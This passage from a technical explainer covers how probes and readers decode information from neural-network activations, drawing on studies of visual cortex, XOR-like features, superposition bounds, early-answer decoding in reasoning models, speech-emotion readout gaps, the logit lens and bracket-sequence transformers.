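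For unrelated points with random values and no tolerance for error, the capacity is 1, so P points need P dimensions. Cover's figure for yes-or-no labels is higher, at two points per weight, because matching a number exactly is harder than putting a point on the correct side of a boundary. Capacity rises with tolerance for error and falls as the manifolds become wider or spread into more dimensions.

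Slatton and colleagues applied the measure to recordings from the visual system of macaque monkeys. They used five levels each of object size, horizontal position and vertical position, with 15 images per level. They needed fewer random dimensions in area V4 than in the raw pixels, and fewer still in the inferior temporal cortex, a later stage of visual processing. Earlier tests with ordinary decoders on held-out images had given the same order.

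The threshold applies to fitting the given patterns, not to predicting new ones. With 75 linearly independent patterns, 75 random dimensions would be enough to fit any values, even shuffled ones, so only a threshold well below 75 is evidence of how the variable is represented. Slatton and colleagues interpret the threshold as the number of neurons a downstream reader needs. This interpretation works best when the signal is spread over the population. If a single neuron carried the signal, each random projection would include a little of that neuron's activity, but a small random sample of neurons would usually miss it.

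The constructed example has a similar threshold for accuracy on new data. A reader needs about 8 random dimensions in case A, 420 in case B and 1,010 in case C to have an even chance of reaching 90% accuracy. The random-projection threshold thus measures how strongly a signal stands out from the other variation, which does not affect the unpenalised full-dimensional reader.

### Reliable signals in low-variance dimensions

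Evidence from the human visual cortex suggests that later components can contain more than noise. *Universal Scale-Free Representations in Human Visual Cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2024) analysed functional MRI recordings from people who each looked at about 10,000 photographs, with repeated presentations. Ordinary PCA can't separate responses to the photographs from noise, because both contribute to the variance. Gauthaman and colleagues therefore used one set of photographs to find matching directions in the responses to different presentations, then tested on held-out photographs whether the responses still rose and fell together along those directions. Noise that is independent between presentations would, on average, add nothing to this shared variation.

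They detected reliable responses to the photographs in dimensions ranked from the first to nearly the ten-thousandth. The signal was about ten times larger than the upper limits they obtained by shuffling the photographs. It declined steadily with rank, with no point after which only noise remained, so they argue that any cut-off would discard a non-negligible amount of information. However, they averaged over groups of dimensions that grew larger with rank, so the results don't show that every later dimension carries a signal.

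For one participant, the variance at rank n fell roughly as $n^{-1.6}$, though the exponent depends on the method of estimation. If that held exactly for 10,000 dimensions, the first 64 would contain 94% of the stimulus-related variance. Keeping only those 64 could still lose useful information, because weak signals can add up across many components. Suppose that 1,000 components each separate two classes by a tenth of a standard deviation, with independent noise. Any one of them gives 52% accuracy. Together they separate the classes by $\sqrt{1000\times0.1^2}=3.2$ standard deviations, which gives an ideal linear reader 94% accuracy. A reader trained on limited data would do worse, since it would have to estimate 1,000 small weights.

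These results are compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding that about 100 components recover most of the score. Their score is the share of variance explained, so it depends most on the largest patterns of activity and would level off early even if thousands of weaker patterns were reliable. They also averaged the recordings within 1,000 regions. Gauthaman and colleagues found that later dimensions vary over shorter distances across the cortex, and regional averaging tends to remove such fine patterns.

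A brain response to photographs may be reliable but still useless for predicting a particular label, such as whether the picture contains an animal. The same is true of the later components of a language model's activations. To find out whether they carry information about a label, a researcher can fit a reader to components 65 and above alone, then check whether adding them to the first 64 improves held-out predictions.

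## Readers more powerful than logistic regression: undecided answers and a nonlinear feature

With unlimited data and no weight penalty, a full-dimensional logistic regression does at least as well as any PCA or random-projection reader, but it is still only the best of the linear readers. Sometimes an activation completely determines the label, yet every linear reader scores at chance, so their scores don't differ.

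### Exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In the coin-flip example from earlier, two coordinates are each +1 or −1, and the label is "yes" when they agree, which is exclusive-or with the answers swapped. The course text *Chapter 8: The XOR Problem* describes exclusive-or as the simplest yes-or-no function that a single-layer perceptron, an early linear classifier, cannot compute.

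To see why, suppose some score $w\cdot x+b$ were positive for both "yes" points and negative for both "no" points. The scores of the "yes" points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2b$, so $b$ would have to be positive. The scores of the "no" points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to $2b$, so $b$ would have to be negative.

With unlimited data, logistic regression learns nothing from these points. When its weights are zero, it gives every point a probability of one half, and the gradient of the log loss is the average of $(\tfrac12-y)\,x$. The two points in each class are negatives of each other, so their terms cancel and the gradient is zero. Because the log loss is convex, zero weights minimize it, and the loss stays at one bit. AUROC is 0.5 for any weights because each class is symmetric about the origin.

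Accuracy is less dependable here. A line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four correctly, for 75% accuracy. On a finite training set, the fitted weights are small but not exactly zero, and the reader classifies a point correctly roughly when that point makes up more than a quarter of the training examples. Its accuracy on new data can therefore be 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on the training sample, and averages 50% over many training sets.

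A neural network with two hidden units solves the problem. Each unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative values with zero, and the total of the two is

$$\max\!\Big(0,\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}\Big)+\max\!\Big(0,-\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}\Big),$$

which equals 1 when the coordinates agree and 0 when they don't. Multiplying the coordinates before logistic regression also works, as mentioned earlier, but supplying every such product is rarely practical for large activations, since 4,096 dimensions have about 8.4 million squares and pairwise products.

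### One feature out of eight

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition, provided a similar case in a trained network. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained the network to detect eight features of short texts, such as whether a text mentions a food or asks a question. After one particular layer, the network represented seven of the features along a single direction each. Entrants had to identify the eighth and explain how the network represented it.

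For each feature, one entrant trained a logistic regression and a small neural network with one hidden layer on the layer's 64-dimensional activations. For seven features, both readers had an AUROC of at least 0.995. For the remaining feature, whether the text mentions a country, logistic regression scored 0.487 and the neural network 0.987. The layer had to encode this feature in some form, because the later layers received only these activations and still identified countries with more than 95% accuracy.

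The entrant then tested simple explanations for how the layer encodes countries. The country label wasn't a logical combination of two other labels, since the best of 63 combinations matched it 51.2% of the time. Assigning each text to the nearer class average gave 49.5% accuracy, so the country texts didn't cluster around one point either. Their activation vectors tended to be shorter, and vector length alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

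That suggested a rule based on squared distances. The entrant took the first eight principal components, added all their squares and pairwise products, and fitted a logistic regression to the result, which raised the AUROC to 0.973. The quadratic part of such a reader has the form $x^\top A x$, and the eigenvectors of $A$ show which directions matter. The largest eigenvalue was more than three times the next, and its eigenvector had a cosine of 0.87 with the logistic reader's direction for food. The squared position along the food direction alone predicted countries with an AUROC of 0.976.

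Texts that mention a country lie close to the boundary between food and non-food texts, and texts that don't lie far from it on either side. Along the food direction, the four kinds of text therefore come in this order:

| Position along the food direction | Food | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Far below the boundary | no | no |
| Just below | no | yes |
| Just above | yes | yes |
| Far above | yes | no |

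A single threshold can separate food from non-food, but not the two middle groups from the two outer ones. The four groups had 365 to 386 texts each, so a linear reader couldn't use food as a clue to countries either.

A ladder of readers that differ only in their number of dimensions would miss this feature. A reader that used two principal components, with their squares and products, had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.487 for logistic regression on all 64 dimensions. A PCA reader can therefore beat the full-dimensional logistic reader even without overfitting, if the classifier applied after PCA is more flexible.

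BlueDot chose this network because it was unusual, so we can't tell from the puzzle how common such features are. Some evidence comes from ordinary language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes 2021 work in which a nonlinear reader recovered sentence structure more accurately than a linear one in several languages.

### Linear representation and linear accessibility

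A linear reader can struggle even when a network stores every feature along its own direction. The idea that networks store features this way is the linear representation hypothesis. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that it combines two different claims. The first, linear representation, is about how the network builds its activations:

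$$x=z_1a_1+z_2a_2+\dots+z_ma_m .$$

Here $z_i$ is the value of feature i for a given text, and $a_i$ is the direction that stores it. The second claim, linear accessibility, is that each feature can be read with a weight vector $b_i$ such that $b_i\cdot x$ is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of $z_i$.

Substituting the first equation into the reader's output shows what can go wrong:

$$b_i\cdot x=z_i\,(b_i\cdot a_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}z_j\,(b_i\cdot a_j).$$

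The sum on the right is interference from other features. If there are no more features than dimensions, the directions can be linearly independent, and suitable readers then cancel the interference completely. With more features than dimensions, some interference is unavoidable. Garg and colleagues therefore assume sparsity, meaning that at most s of the m features are non-zero for any one text. They compare how many dimensions different readers need to recover every feature in every such text:

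| Kind of reading | Dimensions (ignoring constants) |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear | $s\log(m/s)$ are enough |
| Linear | $s^2\log m$ are enough, and at least $\frac{s^2}{\log s}\log\frac ms$ are necessary |

The nonlinear result comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing. Of all the lists of feature values that could have produced the activation, its method selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This estimates all the features together, so the part of the activation explained by one feature no longer counts as evidence for another. A linear reader applies the same weights to the activation whichever other features are active.

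The square in the linear result comes from the worst case, in which all s active features push a reader's output in the same direction. Two random unit vectors in D dimensions typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt D$, so the error in this case is about $s/\sqrt D$, and keeping it below $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $s^2/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions. The factor $\log m$ arises because the inner products of all pairs of features must be small at once.

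Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for yes-or-no features. The bound also applies to logistic readers, because adding an offset and then applying an increasing function such as the logistic $\sigma$ doesn't change the order of the scores.

They also show that a reader's direction can be almost perpendicular to the direction that stores its feature. The reader works if the product $b_i\cdot a_i$ is large enough and the reader's products with the other stored directions are small. Long vectors can meet both conditions at an angle close to 90°. This is another reason, besides shared noise, not to treat a reader's weights as a guide to where the signal is.

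Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate the difference with a million features, 100 of them active at once. They put the requirement at about 920 dimensions for nonlinear reading and 20,000 for linear reading. A typical language model has 4,096, which is enough only for nonlinear reading. These figures result from setting the unknown constants to one:

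$$100\ln(10{,}000)=921,\qquad \frac{100^2}{\ln 100}\ln(10{,}000)=20{,}000 .$$

They are rough guides rather than thresholds. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, nonlinear reading needed about twice as many dimensions as the formula gives, or around 1,800 in this example, which would still fit.

An ordinary logistic reader may still work on a 4,096-dimensional model despite the linear requirement, because the s² bound applies when the reader must succeed on every possible combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that if the directions are random, on the order of $s\log m$ dimensions are enough to read a fixed set of active features with high probability.

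For example, suppose 100 features are active with a value of 1 each, and a reader uses the stored direction of its own feature. The interference is a sum of about 100 random inner products, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100/4096}=0.156$. With a threshold of 0.5, the reader makes a mistake only when the interference exceeds 3.2 standard deviations, which happens about 0.07% of the time, so one reader for one label would be more than 99.9% accurate. Reading all million features of the same text would still produce about 700 mistakes, and someone who knew the directions could pick a combination of features that causes a particular reader to make a mistake.

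Unfamiliar combinations of features are a more practical concern. If feature 1 always occurs with feature 2 in the training data, a linear reader for feature 1 can rely partly on feature 2, and its accuracy falls when feature 1 appears with feature 3 instead. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data in which some combinations appeared only in the test set. They compared a linear reader with a nonlinear method that learns a set of feature directions without labels, then finds a sparse combination of them for each activation. With up to 500 features, the nonlinear method scored 92% on new combinations and the linear reader scored 83%. With many more features, the nonlinear method could no longer learn the right directions and scored lower than the linear reader.

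On real activations, the difference nearly disappeared. On Gemma-2-2B, the nonlinear method averaged 95.79% across eight text-classification tasks, and the linear reader averaged 95.62%. But those tests contained only familiar kinds of text, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds back combinations of concepts in natural language.

### Reading an answer before the model has reasoned

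Using a more powerful reader can also reveal nothing new. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) investigates whether a language model's activations reveal its final answer before it writes out its reasoning. The paper uses DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which the model follows a chain of rules to choose one of several candidates. Every candidate appears once in the puzzle in the same role, so surface features don't reveal the answer. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the paper's two main models, solved 98.7% of the puzzles when it reasoned first.

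Han and colleagues trained four readers on layer-32 activations, averaged over the lines of the puzzle. The simplest was a diagonal scorer, which learns one weight per dimension, and the largest was a neural network with 6.3 million parameters. To maximize the chance of finding a hidden signal, they trained the readers for 120 passes through the data without a weight penalty or early stopping.

Training accuracy rose from 30.0% to 95.9% as the readers got larger. Accuracy on held-out puzzles stayed between 15.7% and 19.3%, close to the 17.6% expected by chance. Han and colleagues scored each reader at several points during training, and none of the 24 scores reached 22.6%, the threshold they had set in advance for a hidden signal. The larger readers had memorised the training answers, as large readers do on control tasks.

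The text of a puzzle determines its answer, so the activations may contain the answer in the information-theoretic sense. But to extract it from a representation of the text alone, the four readers would have had to learn to solve the puzzles from about a thousand examples or fewer. Their failure suggests the activations don't contain a finished answer in a form these readers can easily use. Han and colleagues don't conclude that the answer is absent, because a different reader might find it, or it might be in another layer or in details that the averaging removed.

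### Planting a signal to test the reader

A chance-level score is more informative if the reader would have detected a signal. Han and colleagues tested this by adding an artificial signal to the activations. They used a smaller reader and a later point, just before a wrong candidate appears in the model's reasoning, so the test does not measure the sensitivity of the four readers above.

The smaller reader scores each candidate by comparing the activation x with $a_k$, the model's own activation for that candidate's name:

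$$\text{score}_k=(Ux)\cdot(Va_k).$$

$U$ and $V$ are learned matrices with four rows each, so the reader uses only four directions of $x$, learned using the labels. To plant the answer, Han and colleagues added the correct candidate's $a_k$ to $x$ at full strength, one tenth and three hundredths, and retrained the reader each time.

| Signal added (Han and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
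|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 97.5% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 | 31.7% | 28.9% |
| 0.03 | 24.9% | 21.7% |
| None | 22.1% | 24.0% |
| Chance | 18.6% | 19.2% |

The reader clearly detects the answer at one tenth of full strength. The smallest dose is harder to interpret. With 353 puzzles for Qwen and 308 for Llama, each of the lower scores has a standard error of more than two points. In Llama, the smallest dose appears to reduce accuracy, but this is probably noise. The planted scores also come from a single training run, while the scores with nothing added are medians of three runs.

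The planted signal also suits this reader unusually well, because the reader compares activations with candidates' names and the signal is the activation for one of those names. The network might encode its answer in another direction, or in a nonlinear form like exclusive-or that this reader can't detect however strong it is. Han and colleagues therefore claim only that the reader can detect answers planted this way.

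On a second set of reasoning problems from BIG-Bench Hard, the reader's accuracy was 87.9% for the full-strength signal but 17.7% at one-tenth strength, where chance was 17.3%. A chance-level score on these problems is weaker evidence than one on the first set, even though the reader has the same design.

Planted signals can also show when a test isn't worth running. Han and colleagues looked for early answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and at first represented each option by its text. The reader failed to find even the planted answer, so they recorded the attempt as uninformative. When they instead gave each of the four option positions its own fixed code, the reader found the planted answer at a one-tenth dose with 88.2% accuracy. Its accuracy on unaltered activations was 26.6%, close to the 25% expected by chance. That near-chance result counts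 as a failure to detect an early answer, though again only for this reader and this kind of planted signal.

### A high score for a different target

A high score can also mislead if the reader detects something other than what the researcher intended. Han and colleagues trained readers to predict the final answer at various points in Qwen3.5-4B's written reasoning. Sixteen tokens before the model first named the answer in its conclusion, accuracy was 18.2%, about chance. It rose to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before, then fell to 38.9% two tokens after. The model may settle on its answer just before writing it, or the activation may contain whatever name the model is about to write.

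To separate the next name from the final answer, they took cases where the model hadn't yet named the right candidate and looked at the moment just before it first named a wrong one, when the two always differ. They trained one reader for each target on the same activations.

| Target (Han and colleagues) | Qwen3.5-4B | Chance | Llama-3.1-8B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next candidate named | 96.6% | 23.4% | 86.7% | 24.4% |
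| Final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

Chance is higher for the next name because it's never the correct answer, which leaves one fewer candidate to guess from. Subtracting chance from each score leaves the next name about 70 points ahead in Qwen and 58 in Llama. In an exploratory test on Qwen, replacing the layer-20 activation just before one name with the activation from just before another made the model write the other name 70% of the time, but almost never changed its final answer.

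The activations may contain some information about the final answer despite the low scores. In Qwen, the score was 3.5 points above chance, or about 1.7 standard errors, short of the three that Han and colleagues required. In a larger set of 883 positions, including some after the model had named the correct answer, the score was 4.5 points above chance and passed the threshold. The two margins are similar, so the smaller set may have been too small to reveal a weak signal.

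In another experiment, the order reversed. Han and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer MMLU questions and used a reader that can draw on all earlier positions in the model's reasoning. The reader predicted both the next option letter in the text and the model's final letter, at positions where the two differed. At layer 22, it beat a fixed guess by 23.0 points on the next letter and by 62.8 points on the final one. Before the model had written any option letter, the reader already beat the fixed guess by 40.2 points on the final letter. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the reader gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was following the model's choice rather than solving the questions.

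The sizes of these advantages aren't directly comparable, because the final letter stays the same throughout a response while the next letter changes. The best single guess for each question, chosen with hindsight, would always be right about the final letter but would be right about the next letter only 57.7% of the time.

Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because they changed the model, the task, the positions and the reader all at once. An exploratory run of Qwen3.5-4B on the MMLU questions also favoured the final letter, at layer 19. The same model gave opposite results in the two settings, which suggests that the difference between models isn't the main cause. Even where the final answer is easy to read, the score doesn't show when that answer became fixed, since a model can favour one answer and later switch to another.

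### When a reader fails to train

Unlike logistic regression, a neural-network reader can get stuck during training, and its chance-level score then reflects the failed training rather than the activations.

Han and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to find out what had reversed the order. They trained the reader from the MMLU experiment to predict the next name in the DecisionDepth puzzles. With Qwen3.5-4B, training reduced the loss in only 2 of 12 readers. With Qwen3-8B, one of the three training runs at each layer ended with a higher loss than it started with, and the final losses were about what uniform guessing would give.

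They stopped the comparison without calculating accuracies for these readers. Chance-level accuracies would have suggested that the activations didn't contain the next name, although the much smaller reader had found it in Qwen3.5-4B with 96.6% accuracy. That experiment used different positions and a different mode of reasoning, so the name may have been less readable here, but the activations probably did contain it.

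When training fails, a reader scores poorly even on its training examples. This differs from the memorisation in the four-reader experiment, where the largest reader reached 95.9% on its training examples and failed only on new puzzles. Held-out accuracy is about the same in both cases, so a comparison that includes neural-network readers needs to report their training losses too.

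## What the network itself reads: speech emotion, activation explanations and bracket sequences

Readability depends on the reader, and in most of the experiments so far researchers supplied the reader. The network's own later layers are also a reader, since they turn each activation into an output. Their weights are fixed and were trained for some other purpose, such as predicting the next word. These layers may not use a label that a newly trained logistic regression predicts well, or may depend on information that the regression misses.

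### Four accuracies for one answer

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, compare the network's own reading with that of trained readers. They asked five speech language models, which take in recorded speech and respond in text, whether a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. The recordings came from two collections of acted speech, CREMA-D (4,900 clips from 91 speakers) and VESUS (10,073 clips from 10 speakers). The models answered with a letter from A to D, and the emotion assigned to each letter rotated across four versions of the prompt.

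To choose the letter, a model multiplies its last activation x by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, which gives every possible next token a score. Peng and Nuchged measured four accuracies on the same clips:

- $A_{\text{gen}}$ is the accuracy of the answer the model writes.
- $A_{\text{opt}}$ is the accuracy of picking whichever of the four letters has the highest score.
- $A_{\text{aff}}$ is the accuracy of a trained linear reader (with an offset) that sees only the differences between the four letter scores.
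- $A_{\text{state}}$ is the accuracy of the same kind of reader on the whole activation.

The difference between the last and the first splits exactly into three parts:

$$A_{\text{state}}-A_{\text{gen}}=(A_{\text{opt}}-A_{\text{gen}})+\underbrace{(A_{\text{aff}}-A_{\text{opt}})}_{\text{decision-rule gap}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{state}}-A_{\text{aff}})}_{\text{readout-coverage gap}}.$$

The decision-rule gap is the accuracy the model loses by taking the highest score instead of applying a better rule to the same four scores. The readout-coverage gap is the further accuracy available to a reader that isn't limited to those scores.

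Four scores have three independent differences, and each difference is a weighted sum of the activation's dimensions. The reader behind $A_{\text{aff}}$ is therefore a full-dimensional reader restricted to three directions, much like a PCA-3 or random-3 reader, except that its directions come from the model's own output weights.

| System (Peng and Nuchged) | Clips | Model's answer, % | Decision-rule gap, points (95% interval) | Readout-coverage gap, points (95% interval) | Full activation, % |
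|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | CREMA-D | 90.6 | 3.7 (2.9 to 4.5) | 0.6 (0.2 to 1.0) | 94.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | CREMA-D | 70.3 | 19.7 (19.1 to 20.3) | 6.0 (5.4 to 6.6) | 95.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | CREMA-D | 52.7 | 20.7 (19.3 to 21.9) | 13.8 (12.8 to 14.9) | 87.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | CREMA-D | 39.9 | 18.6 (17.4 to 19.8) | 27.2 (25.8 to 28.6) | 85.7 |
| Phi-4-MM | CREMA-D | 27.9 | 7.5 (6.9 to 8.2) | 36.8 (35.1 to 38.4) | 72.2 |
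| Audio-Flamingo-3 | VESUS | 56.7 | 6.7 (2.4 to 10.7) | 6.2 (1.2 to 10.4) | 69.6 |
| Kimi-Audio | VESUS | 37.0 | 4.0 (2.6 to 5.3) | 25.8 (22.8 to 29.2) | 66.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | VESUS | 36.8 | 6.8 (5.0 to 8.9) | 16.7 (14.5 to 19.1) | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | VESUS | 35.9 | 7.1 (5.1 to 9.2) | 19.9 (16.4 to 23.5) | 62.9 |
| Phi-4-MM | VESUS | 25.9 | 2.6 (1.3 to 4.0) | 28.0 (24.2 to 32.5) | 56.6 |

The remaining term, $A_{\text{opt}}-A_{\text{gen}}$, was effectively zero throughout. On average, the models answered correctly 47.4% of the time, and the full-activation reader was correct 75.2% of the time. The decision rule accounts for 9.7 points of this 27.8-point gap, and readout coverage accounts for the other 18.1. Phi-4-MM answered the CREMA-D questions barely better than chance, although its activations distinguished the emotions fairly well.

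### Repairing the decision rule

A model that favours the letter A whatever it hears will waste some of the evidence in its scores. Peng and Nuchged corrected for this without using emotion labels. They averaged the probability $\hat p_k$ that the model gave to each letter over all the clips, and added an offset to the letter's score:

$$b_k=-\log\hat p_k+\frac14\sum_{j=1}^4\log\hat p_j .$$

For example, if the averages were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the offsets would be −0.59, −0.30, +0.10 and +0.79. The most favoured letter would have to beat the least favoured one by an extra 1.39, which is the logarithm of 0.4/0.1. The correction assumes each of the four letters is the right answer about equally often, which was nearly true here.

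It made the models' written answers more accurate in all ten cases, by 1.0 to 13.9 points, which closed 27% to 87% of the decision-rule gap. So a fixed preference for certain letters explains a good part of that gap, and closing the rest requires a rule that does more than shift the scores.

This kind of repair would not help Phi-4-MM much on CREMA-D. Using only the model's letter scores, the best linear rule reached 35.4% and a small neural network reached 37.6%, compared with 72.2% for the full activation.

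The readout-coverage gap is harder to interpret because one reader has three inputs and the other has thousands, so Peng and Nuchged call it a performance gap. When they tuned the penalty the same way for both readers, the gap changed by at most 1.6 points.

### Three directions from the model, from chance and from labels

To compare readers with equal numbers of inputs, Peng and Nuchged trained three readers at a layer slightly below the output, each on three directions. One used the directions that separate the letter scores. The other two used directions perpendicular to all four letters' output weights, which cannot directly change the letter scores. They drew one of these sets at random, averaging the results over 20 draws, and chose the other using emotion labels from the training speakers. The accuracies below are for new speakers on CREMA-D.

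| System (Peng and Nuchged) | Model's own directions | Random directions | Label-chosen directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 93.7% | 86.9% | 94.0% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 89.0% | 61.8% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 73.2% | 52.8% | 85.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 60.2% | 46.7% | 82.3% |
| Phi-4-MM | 34.2% | 32.0% | 66.8% |

In Phi-4-MM, the directions that determine the answer hold hardly more information about emotion than three random ones. On VESUS they scored 1.8 points lower than random, with an interval that just includes zero. Three directions chosen using the labels, from outside the answer scores, give 66.8%, so the readout-coverage gap in this model can't come only from having thousands of inputs. But using the labels gives these directions an advantage over the model's own, so comparing the two columns doesn't show where most of the information is.

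The readers may also be detecting simpler properties than emotion, such as loudness and pitch. In CREMA-D, angry clips are so much louder than sad ones that loudness alone separates the two with an AUROC of 0.98, and ten simple acoustic measurements, without any activations, give 64.0% accuracy on all four emotions. These properties explain only part of the readers' success, because the label-chosen directions still gave 35 to 75% accuracy across the ten cases (chance is 25%) after Peng and Nuchged removed everything that twenty such measurements could predict.

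### Swapping one speaker's emotion for another's

A model might or might not use the emotion information outside its answer directions. Peng and Nuchged tested this with pairs of clips in which the same person says the same words with different emotions. They took the activation $h_r$ from one clip, replaced its component in a subspace S with the component from the other clip's activation $h_d$, and let the model continue:

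$$\tilde h_r=h_r+P_S(h_d-h_r),$$

where $P_S$ is the projection onto S. They compared four directions spanned by the letters' output weights, four label-chosen directions and four random ones. Swapping the model's own answer directions changed its answer 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points more often than the random swap did. Swapping the label-chosen directions added at most 2.1 points. Only in Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D did that swap reliably move answers toward the other clip's emotion, and then by 1.1 points.

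So directions from which a reader can tell emotions almost perfectly had very little influence on the answer. But the models may still use emotion information outside their answer directions. In Audio-Flamingo-3 on CREMA-D, swapping the four answer directions changed 11.8% of answers, while swapping the whole activation changed 88.3%, so the remaining layers depend heavily on something outside those directions. Even three random directions gave 86.9% accuracy in that model, which suggests that much of the activation carries emotion information. If so, swapping four directions would leave most of the original emotion information in place. Peng and Nuchged accept that the information might be spread over more directions than they replaced.

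The effect of a swap also depended on the layer. In Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, swapping either the model's answer directions or the label-chosen directions at layer 20 moved about 1.4% of answers toward the other clip's emotion. At layer 31, swapping the model's answer directions moved 49.8% of answers, while swapping the label-chosen directions moved 0.6%.

### When a fixed reader beats a trained one

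The output layer can also be used to read earlier layers. In a technique known as the logit lens, researchers apply the model's final normalisation and output weights to an intermediate activation and see which words score highest. The technique needs no training data. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, compared it with a trained reader as part of an audit of activation explanations.

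The audited system has two parts, one that writes an explanation of an activation and one that reconstructs the activation from that explanation. Its developers score an explanation by how closely the reconstruction matches the original. Dingeto replaced individual claims in the explanations with false ones and found that the score depended noticeably on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. An explanation can therefore score well by getting the general topic right, even if it names the wrong person or place.

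Dingeto then took 316 false claims about text that Qwen-2.5-7B had processed and tested whether the correct value could be read from any layer. The value counted as found if a reader ranked it among its top 50 vocabulary items. The trained reader was a ridge regression of matched capacity.

| Layer (Dingeto) | Model's output layer | Trained ridge reader |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| 21 (the explained activation) | 0.6% | 4.7% |
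| 24 | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| 26 | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 27 | 10.1% | 6.0% |

The output layer found about 2 of the 316 values at layer 21 and 32 at layer 27, while the trained reader stayed roughly level. The trained reader was ahead up to layer 24 and behind only in the last two rows. At layer 27 the output layer led by 32 values to 19, or about 1.9 standard errors if the two counts are independent, so the evidence for its rise is stronger than the evidence for its lead. Even at that layer, more than four-fifths of the missed values appeared in neither reader's list.

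The logit lens has fixed weights, but it can still beat a linear reader trained on limited data. The trained reader has to estimate its weights from that sample, which introduces error. The logit lens avoids this error because it uses the model's output layer, which learned a direction for every word when the model was trained on a vast amount of text. But those directions may be the wrong ones for the layer being read. With enough data, a trained linear reader could match the logit lens, because Qwen's final normalisation only rescales the activation, so the lens ranks words just as some linear reader would.

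Case B of the constructed example, where the noise is equal in all 1,024 directions, shows the trade-off. A reader whose weight vector has cosine c with the signal direction reaches an accuracy of $\Phi(2c)$. A fixed reader with a cosine of 0.8 scores 94.5%. A difference-of-means reader trained on 100 examples has a cosine of about 0.53 and scores 85.5%. It matches the fixed reader at about 455 examples and scores 97.0% with 2,000. A fixed reader with a cosine of only 0.1 scores 58%, lower than all of these. The output layer's directions presumably fit the activations badly at layer 21 and much better at layer 27, where the model is about to use them.

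Several more layers normally process an early layer's activation before the model applies the output weights, so a low logit-lens score at that layer doesn't show that the model can't read the value there. Those later layers can also copy the value from other positions in the text, so a higher score later doesn't show that the earlier activation contained it.

### Bracket sequences

Nobody knows exactly which variables a network needs for speech or ordinary text. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) used a task where those variables are clear. They trained small transformers to continue strings of nested brackets, with up to 40 bracket types, in which the last bracket opened must close first. In the string ([{}]), the nesting depth after each symbol is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. To close a bracket, a network needs the type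 of the most recent one still open, called the top of the stack, but it doesn't need the depth.

Sharma and colleagues' main network has two layers and 64-dimensional activations, and it handles 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. They trained readers on activations from its last layer to predict the depth, the top of the stack, and the distance between two symbols in the tree of nested brackets. They also tested the readers on unfamiliar sequences. In one test, they trained on sequences of up to 64 symbols and tested on sequences of at least 128; in another, they trained on nesting up to 4 deep and tested on sequences that reached 8 or more.

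The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the test-set average and negative for anything worse. The last row gives accuracy instead.

| Reader (Sharma and colleagues) | Familiar | Longer | Deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, all 64 dimensions | 0.44 | −2.20 | −1.00 |
| Depth, 10 principal components | 0.08 | −3.25 | −1.88 |
| Distance | −0.17 | −1.98 | −1.18 |
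| Top of stack (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On familiar sequences, the first ten components miss most of the depth information that the full-dimensional reader finds, so this information lies largely in low-variance directions. On unfamiliar sequences, no depth reader had a positive $R^2$ on either test, whether Sharma and colleagues used 8, 16 or 32 components or all 64 dimensions with penalties from 1 to 1,000. Wang and Zhang's image readers had been overfitting, so they recovered when given fewer dimensions or a better penalty. The depth readers, by contrast, had thousands of training positions for at most 64 weights, and simplifying them didn't help.

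The full-dimensional reader's predictions still had a correlation of 0.38 with the true depth on the deeper sequences, so its negative $R^2$ doesn't mean that all the information is gone. The average depth rises from about 1 on sequences like those in its training data to about 5 on the deeper ones, and a reader trained only on shallow nesting can roughly rank positions by depth while predicting the depths themselves badly. The full-dimensional reader's mean squared error was 16.1. Always predicting 1 would have given an error of about 24, and always predicting the test set's average depth, which wasn't available during training, would have given about 8.

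Throughout these tests, the network stayed at least 99.4% accurate on closing brackets far from their opening ones. The comparison with the readers slightly favors the network, because its training data included sequences of up to 512 symbols, while the long sequences were new to the readers.

### Readers outside their training data

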